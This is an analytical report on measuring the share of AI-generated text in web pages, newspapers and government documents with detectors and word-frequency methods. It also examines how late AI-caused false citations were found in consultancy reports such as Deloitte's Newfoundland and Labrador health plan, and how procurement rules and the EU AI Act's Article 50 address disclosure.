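Raising the assumed false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1% hardly changes the estimated share of AI-generated text if a detector flags 8% of a collection, but it reduces the estimate to zero if the detector flags 1%. An estimate below zero means that the assumed false-positive rate is too high for that collection.

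If a survey assumes the wrong false-negative rate, its estimate of the share of AI text will be off in proportion. For example, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram on the web pages that four AI search engines cited, and it flagged about 16% of them. They estimated, from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, that Pangram missed at most 30% of AI text. At that rate, the true share would be about 23%.

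Surveys measure changes in the share of AI-generated text more reliably than the share in any one year. Suppose a detector that catches 90% of AI-generated reports flagged 2% of all reports in 2024 and 8% in 2026. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, the true share rose by 6.7 percentage points. If the rate is 2%, the share rose by 6.8 points, almost the same, because the false flags in the two years mostly cancel out. The comparison is reliable only if the detector's error rates stay the same. If newer AI models are harder to detect, the survey will understate the growth, and if the mix of documents changes, the false-positive rate may change too.

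### Error rates from the wrong documents

A large survey of the web shows how badly an error rate measured on one set of texts can fail on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They ran a free version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars, the perplexity-based detector, on the pages with English text. They set the free Pangram's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the human-written text in a benchmark.

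They then looked at snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, so nearly every flag had to be an error. The free Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. On the bilingual pages, a researcher who trusted the 1% figure and assumed the detector missed 28% of AI text would have calculated an AI share of 39%, when the true share was close to zero.

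The false flags also clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them. If a ministry publishes hundreds of reports in one template, a detector could falsely flag many of them for the same reason.

False-negative rates can mislead too. The free version of Pangram had trained on text from one of the benchmarks and scored almost perfectly on that benchmark. Including those results would have raised the share of AI text it seemed to catch from 73% to 90% and lowered the final estimate by about a fifth. In other languages, it caught only 36% of AI text.

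Visokay and colleagues used separate error rates for different kinds of page and estimated that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The figure was 29.5% for .com addresses and 5.8% for .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies. But the .gov figure had risen by only 4.0 points since December 2021, so the estimate was already about 1.8% a year before ChatGPT came out. Some of the 5.8% is therefore probably leftover error, which makes the 4.0-point rise better evidence of AI use than the 5.8% itself.

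The commercial detector Pangram 4 did far better on old pages, flagging 2 of 20,100, or about 1 in 10,000, even with "Mixed" verdicts counted as flags. That is close to the company's advertised false positive rate, although Pangram may have trained on some of those pages.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) ran the free Pangram detector on 490,000 English pages from the same archive, but reported the flagged shares without a correction. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. The .gov share represents only about five of 669 pages, and it was already 0.41% in early 2021.

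The gap between 0.76% and 5.8% comes mostly from differences in method. Pew flagged only about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, so it must have used a stricter threshold than Visokay and colleagues. A stricter threshold misses more AI text, and Pew did not adjust its estimate for the pages it missed. Both surveys found far less AI text on .gov pages than on .com pages, which is the safer conclusion.

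A survey's result also depends on which pages are in the denominator. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The share of all pages is much lower because most of the pages published before then are still online.

### Government documents in the United States and China

The closest study of official writing is *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026). Atkinson and O'Bryan ran Pangram on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources, which they call streams. The documents date from 2021, the baseline year, and from 2024 to April 25, 2026.

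For each document, Pangram gave the fraction of the text it considered AI-generated, from 0 to 1. The table gives the average for each stream, with the 95% interval for 2026:

| Stream | Documents in 2026 | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, internet regulator | 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
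| Chinese science ministry, work briefings | 42 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| Chinese State Council, policy documents | 19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese government website, policy commentary | 100 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese ministries, policy documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
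| DARPA, US defence research agency (news) | 13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| *Federal Register*, US official journal | 86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| White House science office (news) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Four streams had a statistically significant signal in 2026, meaning that the interval excluded zero. They were *PLA Daily*, the internet regulator, the science ministry and *Military Review*. The average was 0.07 across the Chinese streams (interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 across the American streams (0.01 to 0.11).

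These averages don't show that China's government uses more AI than America's. The intervals overlap almost completely, and every stream counts equally, so the averages depend on which streams are in the sample. Without the three Chinese streams near zero, the Chinese average would be about 0.13.

Some of the American samples are also tiny. An average of 0.08 over 13 DARPA articles equals about one fully flagged article. Atkinson and O'Bryan calculated their intervals by repeatedly redrawing documents from each sample. All five documents from the White House science office scored zero, so every redraw gave zero and the office's interval is exactly zero. Even if AI had written 45% of the office's news items, a sample of five would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

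The 2021 documents are the strongest part of the study because they come close to an archive test of official writing. Pangram flagged almost nothing in these 864 documents, 495 of them in Chinese. If official style alone caused flags, the 2021 documents should have had them too. Some of the *Military Review* articles still included the website's menus, but if the 2021 articles had the same menus, these cannot explain the rise. However, Pangram may have trained on some of the 2021 documents, and most of the 2021 documents were news items, notices and essays, not long reports.

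Atkinson and O'Bryan see different patterns in the two countries. In the United States, the signal was strongest in publications that come after policy work, such as essays on army doctrine and articles about finished research. It was absent or very weak in documents from the White House science office and in the *Federal Register*, which are closer to making policy. In China, it was strong at the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, and at the science ministry.

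The contrast is weaker if one compares documents instead of institutions. The regulator's stream includes news and commentary as well as rules, and the fully flagged example that Atkinson and O'Bryan print is an essay praising a new policy. Formal policy documents scored close to zero in both countries. But genre can't fully explain the difference, because the commentary on the Chinese government's website also scored close to zero.

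Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that differences in genre and publishing habits make countries hard to compare. They also warn that paraphrasing and deliberate evasion can defeat detectors, and that flagged text may reflect the staff who produce documents more than senior policymakers. Independent evidence on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited. The low 2021 scores make frequent false positives unlikely, so the main uncertainty is how much AI text Pangram misses. If it missed half of the AI text in Chinese, the true Chinese average would be about 0.14, twice the published figure.

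The study proposes running the same analysis every month on a fixed set of sources to complement official inventories of AI use. A rise in detected AI text would be a reason to look at procurement records or conduct interviews. The study advises against "confident document-level claims", so a journalist who used it to accuse a ministry of publishing an AI-written notice would be going against that advice.

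Pangram helped pay for the work with a grant, and Atkinson and O'Bryan used only Pangram's detector. The documents are public, so a rival company or an independent group could repeat the test with a different detector.

### AI use in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total. Two of the co-authors, Emi and Spero, are from Pangram.

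Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The share exceeded 15% at some owners' newspapers and stayed under 1% at others. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, not staff.

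Russell and colleagues checked for false positives in 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, of which Pangram had flagged five. That false-positive rate of 0.10% is about 100 times the rate Pangram reports for news, but small compared with the 9.1% share flagged in the survey. Correcting for this rate and for a false-negative rate of 10% gives a true share of about 10%.

However, national opinion pages may be a poor guide to small local newspapers. In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, Pangram wrongly labelled up to 2.8% of human texts "AI" or "Mixed". If that rate applied to local news, the true share would be about 7%.

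Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any AI use. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. False positives could hardly explain the lack of disclosure, because a false-positive rate of 0.10% would account for only about two of the 200 articles. But some of the mixed articles may have involved only light AI editing, which many editors would not expect a reporter to disclose.

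The researchers also followed ten reporters who had published before ChatGPT and whose recent work included at least three flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before November 2022 and 40% of those from 2025. These reporters are not typical, since the researchers selected them for their flags, but comparing each reporter's old and new articles helps check whether Pangram is flagging personal style.

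### When two detectors disagree

Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI-generated. They counted GPTZero's "Mixed" verdicts as AI:

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of the articles, but GPTZero labeled 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram labeled AI-generated as human-written. The detectors would agree more often on ordinary news, because human-written articles are much more common there than in this sample.

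In a survey of 10,000 articles, at the rates in the newspaper study, Pangram would label about 520 AI and 390 mixed, for a total of 910. GPTZero would flag about 410 of the 520, plus 2% of the roughly 9,090 that Pangram labelled human, or about 180 more. The comparison left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, so GPTZero's total could be from 590 to 980, depending on how many of those 390 it flagged.

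The two totals could therefore be nearly the same even though the detectors disagreed about almost 300 articles. Similar totals are weak evidence that either detector is right about a particular article. They are also weak evidence that the total is right, because the articles a detector wrongly flags may offset the AI-written ones it misses.

GPTZero probably missed most of the roughly 110 articles, out of 10,000, that Pangram flagged but GPTZero considered human. If GPTZero were right about them, Pangram's false-positive rate would be about 1.2%, twelve times its rate on the older opinion pieces. GPTZero may have missed some partly because it reports low-confidence verdicts as "Human". Russell and colleagues suspect that the detectors also treat mixed text differently.

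For a survey that uses GPTZero, a false-negative rate of around 20% might be more realistic than the 1% or less that GPTZero had on plain AI text in Epoch AI's test.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI-generated text in a collection without classifying individual documents. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) does this for peer reviews at AI conferences. In one conference's reviews, "meticulous" became almost 35 times as common after ChatGPT's release, and "commendable" almost 10 times as common.

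Suppose that "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by people and 31 of every 1,000 by a chatbot (these numbers are invented). If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the AI share is

(4 − 1) / (31 − 1) = 10%

This is the correction formula again, with the word as the detector. "Meticulous" would be a very poor test of single sentences, because it would miss 97% of the AI ones, but it works well across a million sentences if the two reference rates are right. In a report of 1,000 sentences, one more or one fewer use of the word would change the estimate by over 3 percentage points, so an author who likes the word would make the estimate unreliable.

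Liang and colleagues used all non-technical adjectives instead of one word. They measured how often each adjective appeared in older human reviews and in reviews that they had asked a chatbot to write. From these rates they calculated two probabilities for every sentence x in the new collection: P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if an AI did. They then found the AI share b that made the whole collection most probable, which is the value that maximises

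Σ log[ (1 − b)P(x) + bQ(x) ]

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (Liang et al., 2024) estimates that AI wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in peer reviews for AI conferences, depending on the conference. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase after ChatGPT's release. In tests on collections with known AI shares of up to 25%, the method's estimates were never off by more than 2.4 percentage points.

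Text in which a chatbot corrected only the spelling and grammar hardly raised the estimate, but prose that a chatbot expanded from a reviewer's outline counted almost entirely as AI text. So the estimate, like a detector's flag, includes text whose ideas came from a person.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to official and corporate writing. It estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 13.7% of the text in United Nations press releases by the third quarter of 2024, up from 3.1% in early 2023. The estimate for corporate press releases on the distribution service Newswire was 23.8%.

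Both figures are probably a little high. When the researchers tested the method on older UN press releases with no AI text, it estimated an AI share of 2.5%, and when the true share was 10%, it estimated 13.1%. Based on these results, an estimate of 13.7% corresponds to a true share of about 10.6%, and the Newswire figure to about 21%.

The method can also undercount AI text, because it misses text that people have edited heavily and text from models that imitate human writing well. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their results as a lower bound. They also found that growth had slowed by 2024. That could mean most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or that newer models no longer overused the same words. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right unless they keep updating the reference texts.

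Elazar and Antoniak ran both methods on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers. The preprint server arXiv had restricted unpublished review papers, which summarise earlier research, because of an influx of AI-generated ones. They wanted to know whether review papers really contained more AI text than other papers. The table gives the estimated AI share:

| | Word frequencies, 2023 | Pangram, 2023 | Word frequencies, 2025 | Pangram, 2025 |
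|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 7.4% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

Both methods found that the AI share rose steeply and was higher among review papers, but their 2025 estimates for review papers differ by 15 percentage points. The word-frequency estimates are already corrected for false positives, separately for review papers and other papers. Separate corrections were essential because, on papers from before ChatGPT, the uncorrected word method gave an AI share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the others. Pangram flagged none of these earlier papers.

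The part of the document that researchers test can matter as much as the method. Elazar and Antoniak also ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose titles and abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 58% of the full texts. A survey of government reports that tested only the executive summaries could likewise overstate the share of AI-written reports.

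## Late discovery and the oversight of AI-written documents

Surveys can estimate how many reports contain AI text, but a minister who acts on one report needs to know whether anybody checked it. If a newspaper finds invented sources in that report six months after publication, it may be that nobody did, but that inference depends much more on what the newspaper found than on how long it took to find it.

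### From a week to nine months

The table lists seven documents in order of discovery lag. Six had false references, and for these the lag ends when somebody first publicly challenged the references, even if nobody mentioned AI until later. For the seventh, Deloitte's staffing report for Wellington City Council, the lag ends when the mayor said that AI had written "large chunks" of it. The Independent is an online news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada.

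| Document | Published | Challenged | Lag | Who challenged it | Its use by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, US government | May 22, 2025 | May 29, 2025 | 7 days | NOTUS reporters | The government's account of childhood disease |
| Draft AI policy, South Africa | April 2026 | April 2026 | Under a month | Journalists | A draft, not yet in force |
| Welfare review, Deloitte Australia | July 4, 2025 | Late August 2025 | About 7 weeks | An academic | The department's review of its welfare penalties |
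| Health workforce plan, Deloitte Canada | May 29, 2025 | November 22, 2025 | 177 days | The Independent | A guide to ten years of hiring |
| Loyalty fraud report, EY Canada | Late 2025 | 2026 | Exact dates unclear | GPTZero | A source for an article in over 60 newspapers |
| AI agents report, KPMG | October 28, 2025 | June 12, 2026 | 227 days | GPTZero | A source for press articles |
| Wellington staffing report, Deloitte | November 25, 2025 | September 1, 2026 | 280 days | The mayor | An argument for cutting 330 posts |

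The South African dates come from iAfrica, and the Wellington dates come from News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report…* (2026). The council had already found a string of errors in the Wellington report when the mayor mentioned AI, so somebody had checked its figures before the lag ended. The table omits Anthropic's training-data disclosure because the article that flagged it doesn't give the disclosure's date.

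Most of the delay between publication and discovery passed before anyone had a reason to check the reports. GPTZero began searching for faulty consultancy reports in 2026, so it could not have exposed KPMG's report in the weeks after publication. The Independent published its findings on the health plan two months after a scandal over invented sources in another report for the same province.

### Documents that nobody caught

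Discovery lags can be measured only for documents that have been caught, so they are probably too short to represent faulty reports in general. In a hypothetical example, 100 reports with invented references come out on the same day, and outsiders expose 5% of the remaining undetected reports each month. After a year, they will have exposed 46 reports, with an average lag of about six months, and the other 54 will be missing from the data. If the search continued until all 100 were found, the average lag would be 20 months.

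The table also leaves out every report that an editor repaired before publication, so it cannot be used to work out how often review succeeds. Suppose reviewers removed invented references from 950 of 1,000 faulty drafts, and outsiders later exposed 10 of the remaining 50. The public would see ten scandals, just as it would if there had been only 50 faulty drafts and no reviewers.

### What a late discovery proves

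An invented reference in a published report shows that either nobody checked it or somebody did and left it in. The report may still have been reviewed, because a reviewer can examine the recommendations and the arithmetic without looking up the references, or may look up only a sample. GPTZero found 9 fabricated references among the 522 in the MAHA report, and someone who looked up 25 at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all nine. In EY's report it counted 16 out of 27. If that count is right, someone who looked up three at random would have had only a 6% chance of missing them all. EY's references are therefore good evidence that nobody made even a token check of the bibliography, but those in the MAHA report are not.

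Text can also change after review. In September 2025, Radio-Canada reported AI-generated errors in Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools. According to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, the Accord's authors said the errors had probably arisen inside the government after they submitted their draft. If so, no check of that draft could have caught them.

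A detector's flag is much weaker evidence that nobody reviewed a report than that AI wrote it. Suppose an official has a chatbot draft a chapter, then checks every figure and corrects two. Nearly all the wording stays the same, so a detector would flag the chapter about as readily as if the official had never read it. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely with or without a review doesn't change the odds that one took place. Heavy rewriting might lower the detector's score, but checking facts rarely requires it.

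Using AI to draft a report is not itself an error. The double-counted posts and outdated figures in Deloitte's Wellington report would be just as serious if a consultant had written the whole report.

The time between a report's publication and the discovery of its faults is weak evidence of how well the report was reviewed, because review normally happens before publication and the delay depends on what outsiders do afterwards. A long delay can still increase the harm, because people have more time to rely on the faulty report.

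### The case against undisclosed drafting

Some people object to undisclosed AI drafting even when the content is right. The European Commission argues in *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* that people who know they are reading AI-generated content can better decide how far to trust it. A reader who cannot check a ten-year forecast has to judge it partly by who made it and how much care they took.

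Clients also have a financial reason to want to know whether a report was written with AI. In The Canadian Press's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026), Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University in Newfoundland, says AI saves contractors time and money. He thinks governments should therefore expect better reports, with more interviews and a fuller account of the methods. A client who doesn't know the contractor used AI can't ask for these improvements on that basis.

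Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained about Deloitte's health plan. In The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*, Bruce argues that researchers should review the literature first and draw conclusions from it. If a consultant writes the conclusion and then asks a chatbot for a supporting citation, the source played no part in reaching that conclusion, even if it exists. People worked this way long before chatbots, however, so Bruce's objection is to bad research more than to AI.

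The arguments about trust and price are persuasive when a client is paying for expert judgement, but weaker for a routine summary that any reader can compare with the original. They also depend on whether the client knew that AI was used. A consultancy may have told its client without disclosing it in the published report, and an outsider with a detector cannot tell whether that happened.

### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

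In 2023, the Liberal government of Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte to plan the province's health workforce. The province paid about C$1.6 million for the 526-page plan. The Canadian Press obtained the contract through an access-to-information request and found no provisions on AI.

The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Health Human Resources Plan on May 29, 2025. The plan projected staffing needs in 21 occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations. The government's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025) states that work on many of these was already underway, so the plan's false citations cannot have prompted all of it. In June, the government chose Deloitte for another job, a review of nursing staff.

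On November 22, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four citations in the plan were false. One credited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and several colleagues with a study of whether a retention programme for rural nurses was cost-effective. MacLeod said the team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it. Another credited Gail Tomblin Murphy, a health researcher, with a paper on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment. Tomblin Murphy said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

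The plan cited these papers for its claims that incentives save money in the long run and that local recruitment is usually the cheapest option. Both claims may be true, but the cited evidence does not exist. The Independent confirmed this by asking the researchers, which anyone at Deloitte or the health department could have done before publication.

Deloitte admitted the errors and stood by its recommendations. It said it had used AI only for a small number of citations, not to write the plan. The health department later said the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect. That is plausible for the staffing projections, which presumably rest on workforce data, but it does not defend the claims about incentives and recruitment.

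Deloitte also reviewed the government's first draft reply to the press. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, describes internal emails from November 20, 2025, two days before the story came out. An hour before The Independent's deadline, a government press officer circulated a reply and noted that the health minister, the deputy minister and "Deloitte" had approved it. Less than an hour later, the same officer wrote that Deloitte had "requested a small edit". The minister, Lela Evans, was not comfortable with the response and wrote her own, which the government eventually sent.

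The government blacked out both the draft and the edit before releasing the emails. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review of the citations. A request for a small edit fits that explanation, though the note that Deloitte had approved the reply suggests a somewhat larger role. Even a limited role in the reply was awkward, because the government was supposed to be questioning Deloitte and was the party best placed to demand its drafting records.

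Bruce took the complaint to CPA NL, which regulates the province's accountants, and it decided to investigate. On May 28, 2026, however, it told Bruce that it could not, because the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with CPA NL. The accounting firm Deloitte LLP is registered, but neither it nor any CPA NL member had any part in the plan. The committee therefore never considered whether the complaint was justified. Brake reported the refusal that August.

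The government's 2025 announcement named Deloitte Inc. as the plan's author, so the obstacle was public from the start. But Bruce points out that the plan used only the brand name "Deloitte" until the last page. Bruce argues that the consultants benefit from the accountants' reputation without being bound by the same rules.

### New procurement rules

The province changed its contract templates on December 2, 2025, ten days after the story, and its bidding forms on January 15, 2026. According to The Independent, suppliers must declare every intended or potential use of AI in the work. The province may assess the risks of that use before or after it awards a contract, with any tools it considers necessary, and suppliers must switch off AI functions if the province asks. Barry Petten, the minister responsible, told The Canadian Press that the province could also audit a supplier's AI use.

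These rules are stricter than most in Canada. The Canadian Press asked the other provinces about theirs. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no provisions on AI in procurement, and Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick had them only for information technology. Alberta asks companies to be able to explain their use of AI and to keep records in case of an audit.

If the new rules had applied in 2023, Deloitte would have had to declare any plan to use AI for citations, and the province could have audited it. But bidders fill in the form before they write the report, so even an honest declaration does not show whether the footnotes are accurate. Neither news outlet mentions a requirement to check references before the province pays. In March 2026, the health department said it was still reviewing its options for compensation from Deloitte.

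### Checks inside and outside

The people who write or commission a report can make checks that outsiders cannot. The table compares how well different checks would have worked in the seven cases:

| Check | Who can make it | Six reports with false references | Wellington report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every reference before publication | Authors, client, publisher | Would have caught all six | Would have missed the errors in the staff figures |
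| Read the drafts and chatbot logs | Authors, client if the contract allows | Could have shown where the references came from | Could have settled whether AI wrote it |
| Require suppliers to declare AI use | Client | Could have revealed AI use in the two Deloitte reports | Could have revealed AI use |
| Look up references after publication | Anyone | Caught all six, after the lags above | Would have missed the errors in the staff figures |
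| Run an AI-text detector | Anyone | Would have missed the false references | Might have flagged prose, but not the errors |

Looking up every reference is the only check that would have stopped all six reports with false references, and it takes little work. At five minutes each, checking the 141 references in Deloitte's A$440,000 Australian report would have taken about 12 hours, and checking the 522 in the MAHA report would have taken about 44. A reference checker would shorten the work.

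A check before payment also gives the client more power, because a client who finds false references can refuse to accept the report. The Australian government had to recover A$98,000 from Deloitte after publication. A client's check would not have worked for the EY and KPMG reports, because the firms published these themselves and only their own editors could have stopped them.

Drafting records are the best evidence of who wrote the prose, as the inquiry into Dartmouth's provost showed. They are less useful as a routine check, because somebody has to read them and know what to look for. A reviewer who saw in a log that a consultant had asked a chatbot for sources would have good reason to check those sources, but could not tell from the log which ones were false.

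Access-to-information laws give outsiders some of the records that insiders have. Reporters used these laws to get Deloitte's contract with Newfoundland and Labrador and the government's emails about the plan. But the government redacted the most interesting passages, and the laws usually don't give the public access to a private firm's own drafts.

### Australian AI statements and US inventories

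Some governments require their agencies to disclose how they use AI in general. Australia introduced such a policy in August 2024. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 federal bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101. They found none from the other 72 (42%), but may have missed a few because they counted only pages with a title such as "AI Transparency Statement". They left out defence and intelligence bodies because the policy exempts them.

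The statements were short, with a median of 498 words. All of them covered compliance with regulations, and over 92% described some kind of monitoring, but only about 41% defined AI. A typical statement required a university-level reader, according to a standard readability formula.

The statements describe an agency's practices and do not list the documents in which it used AI. Even a perfect statement about the department's own use of AI would not have revealed the false footnotes in the welfare review that Deloitte supplied.

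Federal agencies in the United States must publish inventories of their AI uses. Atkinson and O'Bryan explain that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses are exempt, and that auditors have found the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. The MAHA report was about children's health, so the exemptions do not explain the failure to catch it. Even an inventory entry such as "staff use a chatbot for drafting" would not have identified which report to check.

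The exemptions matter more for monitoring AI use across government. Among American sources, Atkinson and O'Bryan found the highest shares of flagged text in *Military Review* and DARPA news, which both belong to the exempt Defense Department. Outsiders can still follow trends at an exempt agency by running a detector on its public documents.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a label on individual texts. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose any use of AI to generate or manipulate that text. The organisation is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

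This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union amended the AI Act that year and postponed several other rules, but not this one. In Article 50, the amendment replaced only a paragraph on codes of practice. A separate provision gave makers of generative AI systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not give publishers extra time to label AI text.

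The European Commission (2026) interprets the exemption narrowly. Its guidelines, dated July 20, 2026, define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, who must at least check the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a cursory approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if somebody uses AI to change the substance after the final approval. It would therefore not protect a report with errors like those in the Education Accord, if the Accord's authors are right about how the errors arose. The Commission calls the guidelines a first interpretation, so courts may read the law differently.

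Article 50 does not require labels on any of the seven documents, because all of them were published before August 2, 2026. Their publishers were also outside the EU, with the possible exception of KPMG International, whose report was about companies around the world. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is in the EU, but its reports with false footnotes date from 2025, which is also too early for the requirement to apply.

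The rule might have worked in some cases if it had applied everywhere from the start. A government that used AI for the MAHA report or the South African policy would have had to check the facts or add a label. A thorough check would have removed the false references, and a label would at least have warned readers, though without identifying which references were false.

It is less clear how the guidelines apply to the commissioned reports. They exclude a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations, because the consultant does not publish it, but they do not cover cases where the client puts such a report on its website. In a separate answer, the European Commission says that an organisation is responsible for AI that contractors operate on its behalf and under its control. A consultancy that uses its own chatbot to write a report may not fit that description, so it is unclear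 whether Deloitte or the government would have had to label the health plan.

Because of the exemption, a missing label may mean that people wrote the text, that AI wrote it and people reviewed it, or that the publisher broke the law. A detector might help outsiders tell whether AI wrote the text, but not whether leaving it unlabelled was lawful.

Outsiders can complain to the authority that enforces the EU AI Act in their country, which can ask the publisher to explain its labelling. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a company, and €750,000 for an EU agency such as ENISA. Because a publisher may lawfully leave reviewed AI text unlabelled, a detector's flag on accurate prose would be a poor reason to complain. An invented reference would be a good reason if there is evidence that AI produced the text, because it casts doubt on the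 required fact-check.
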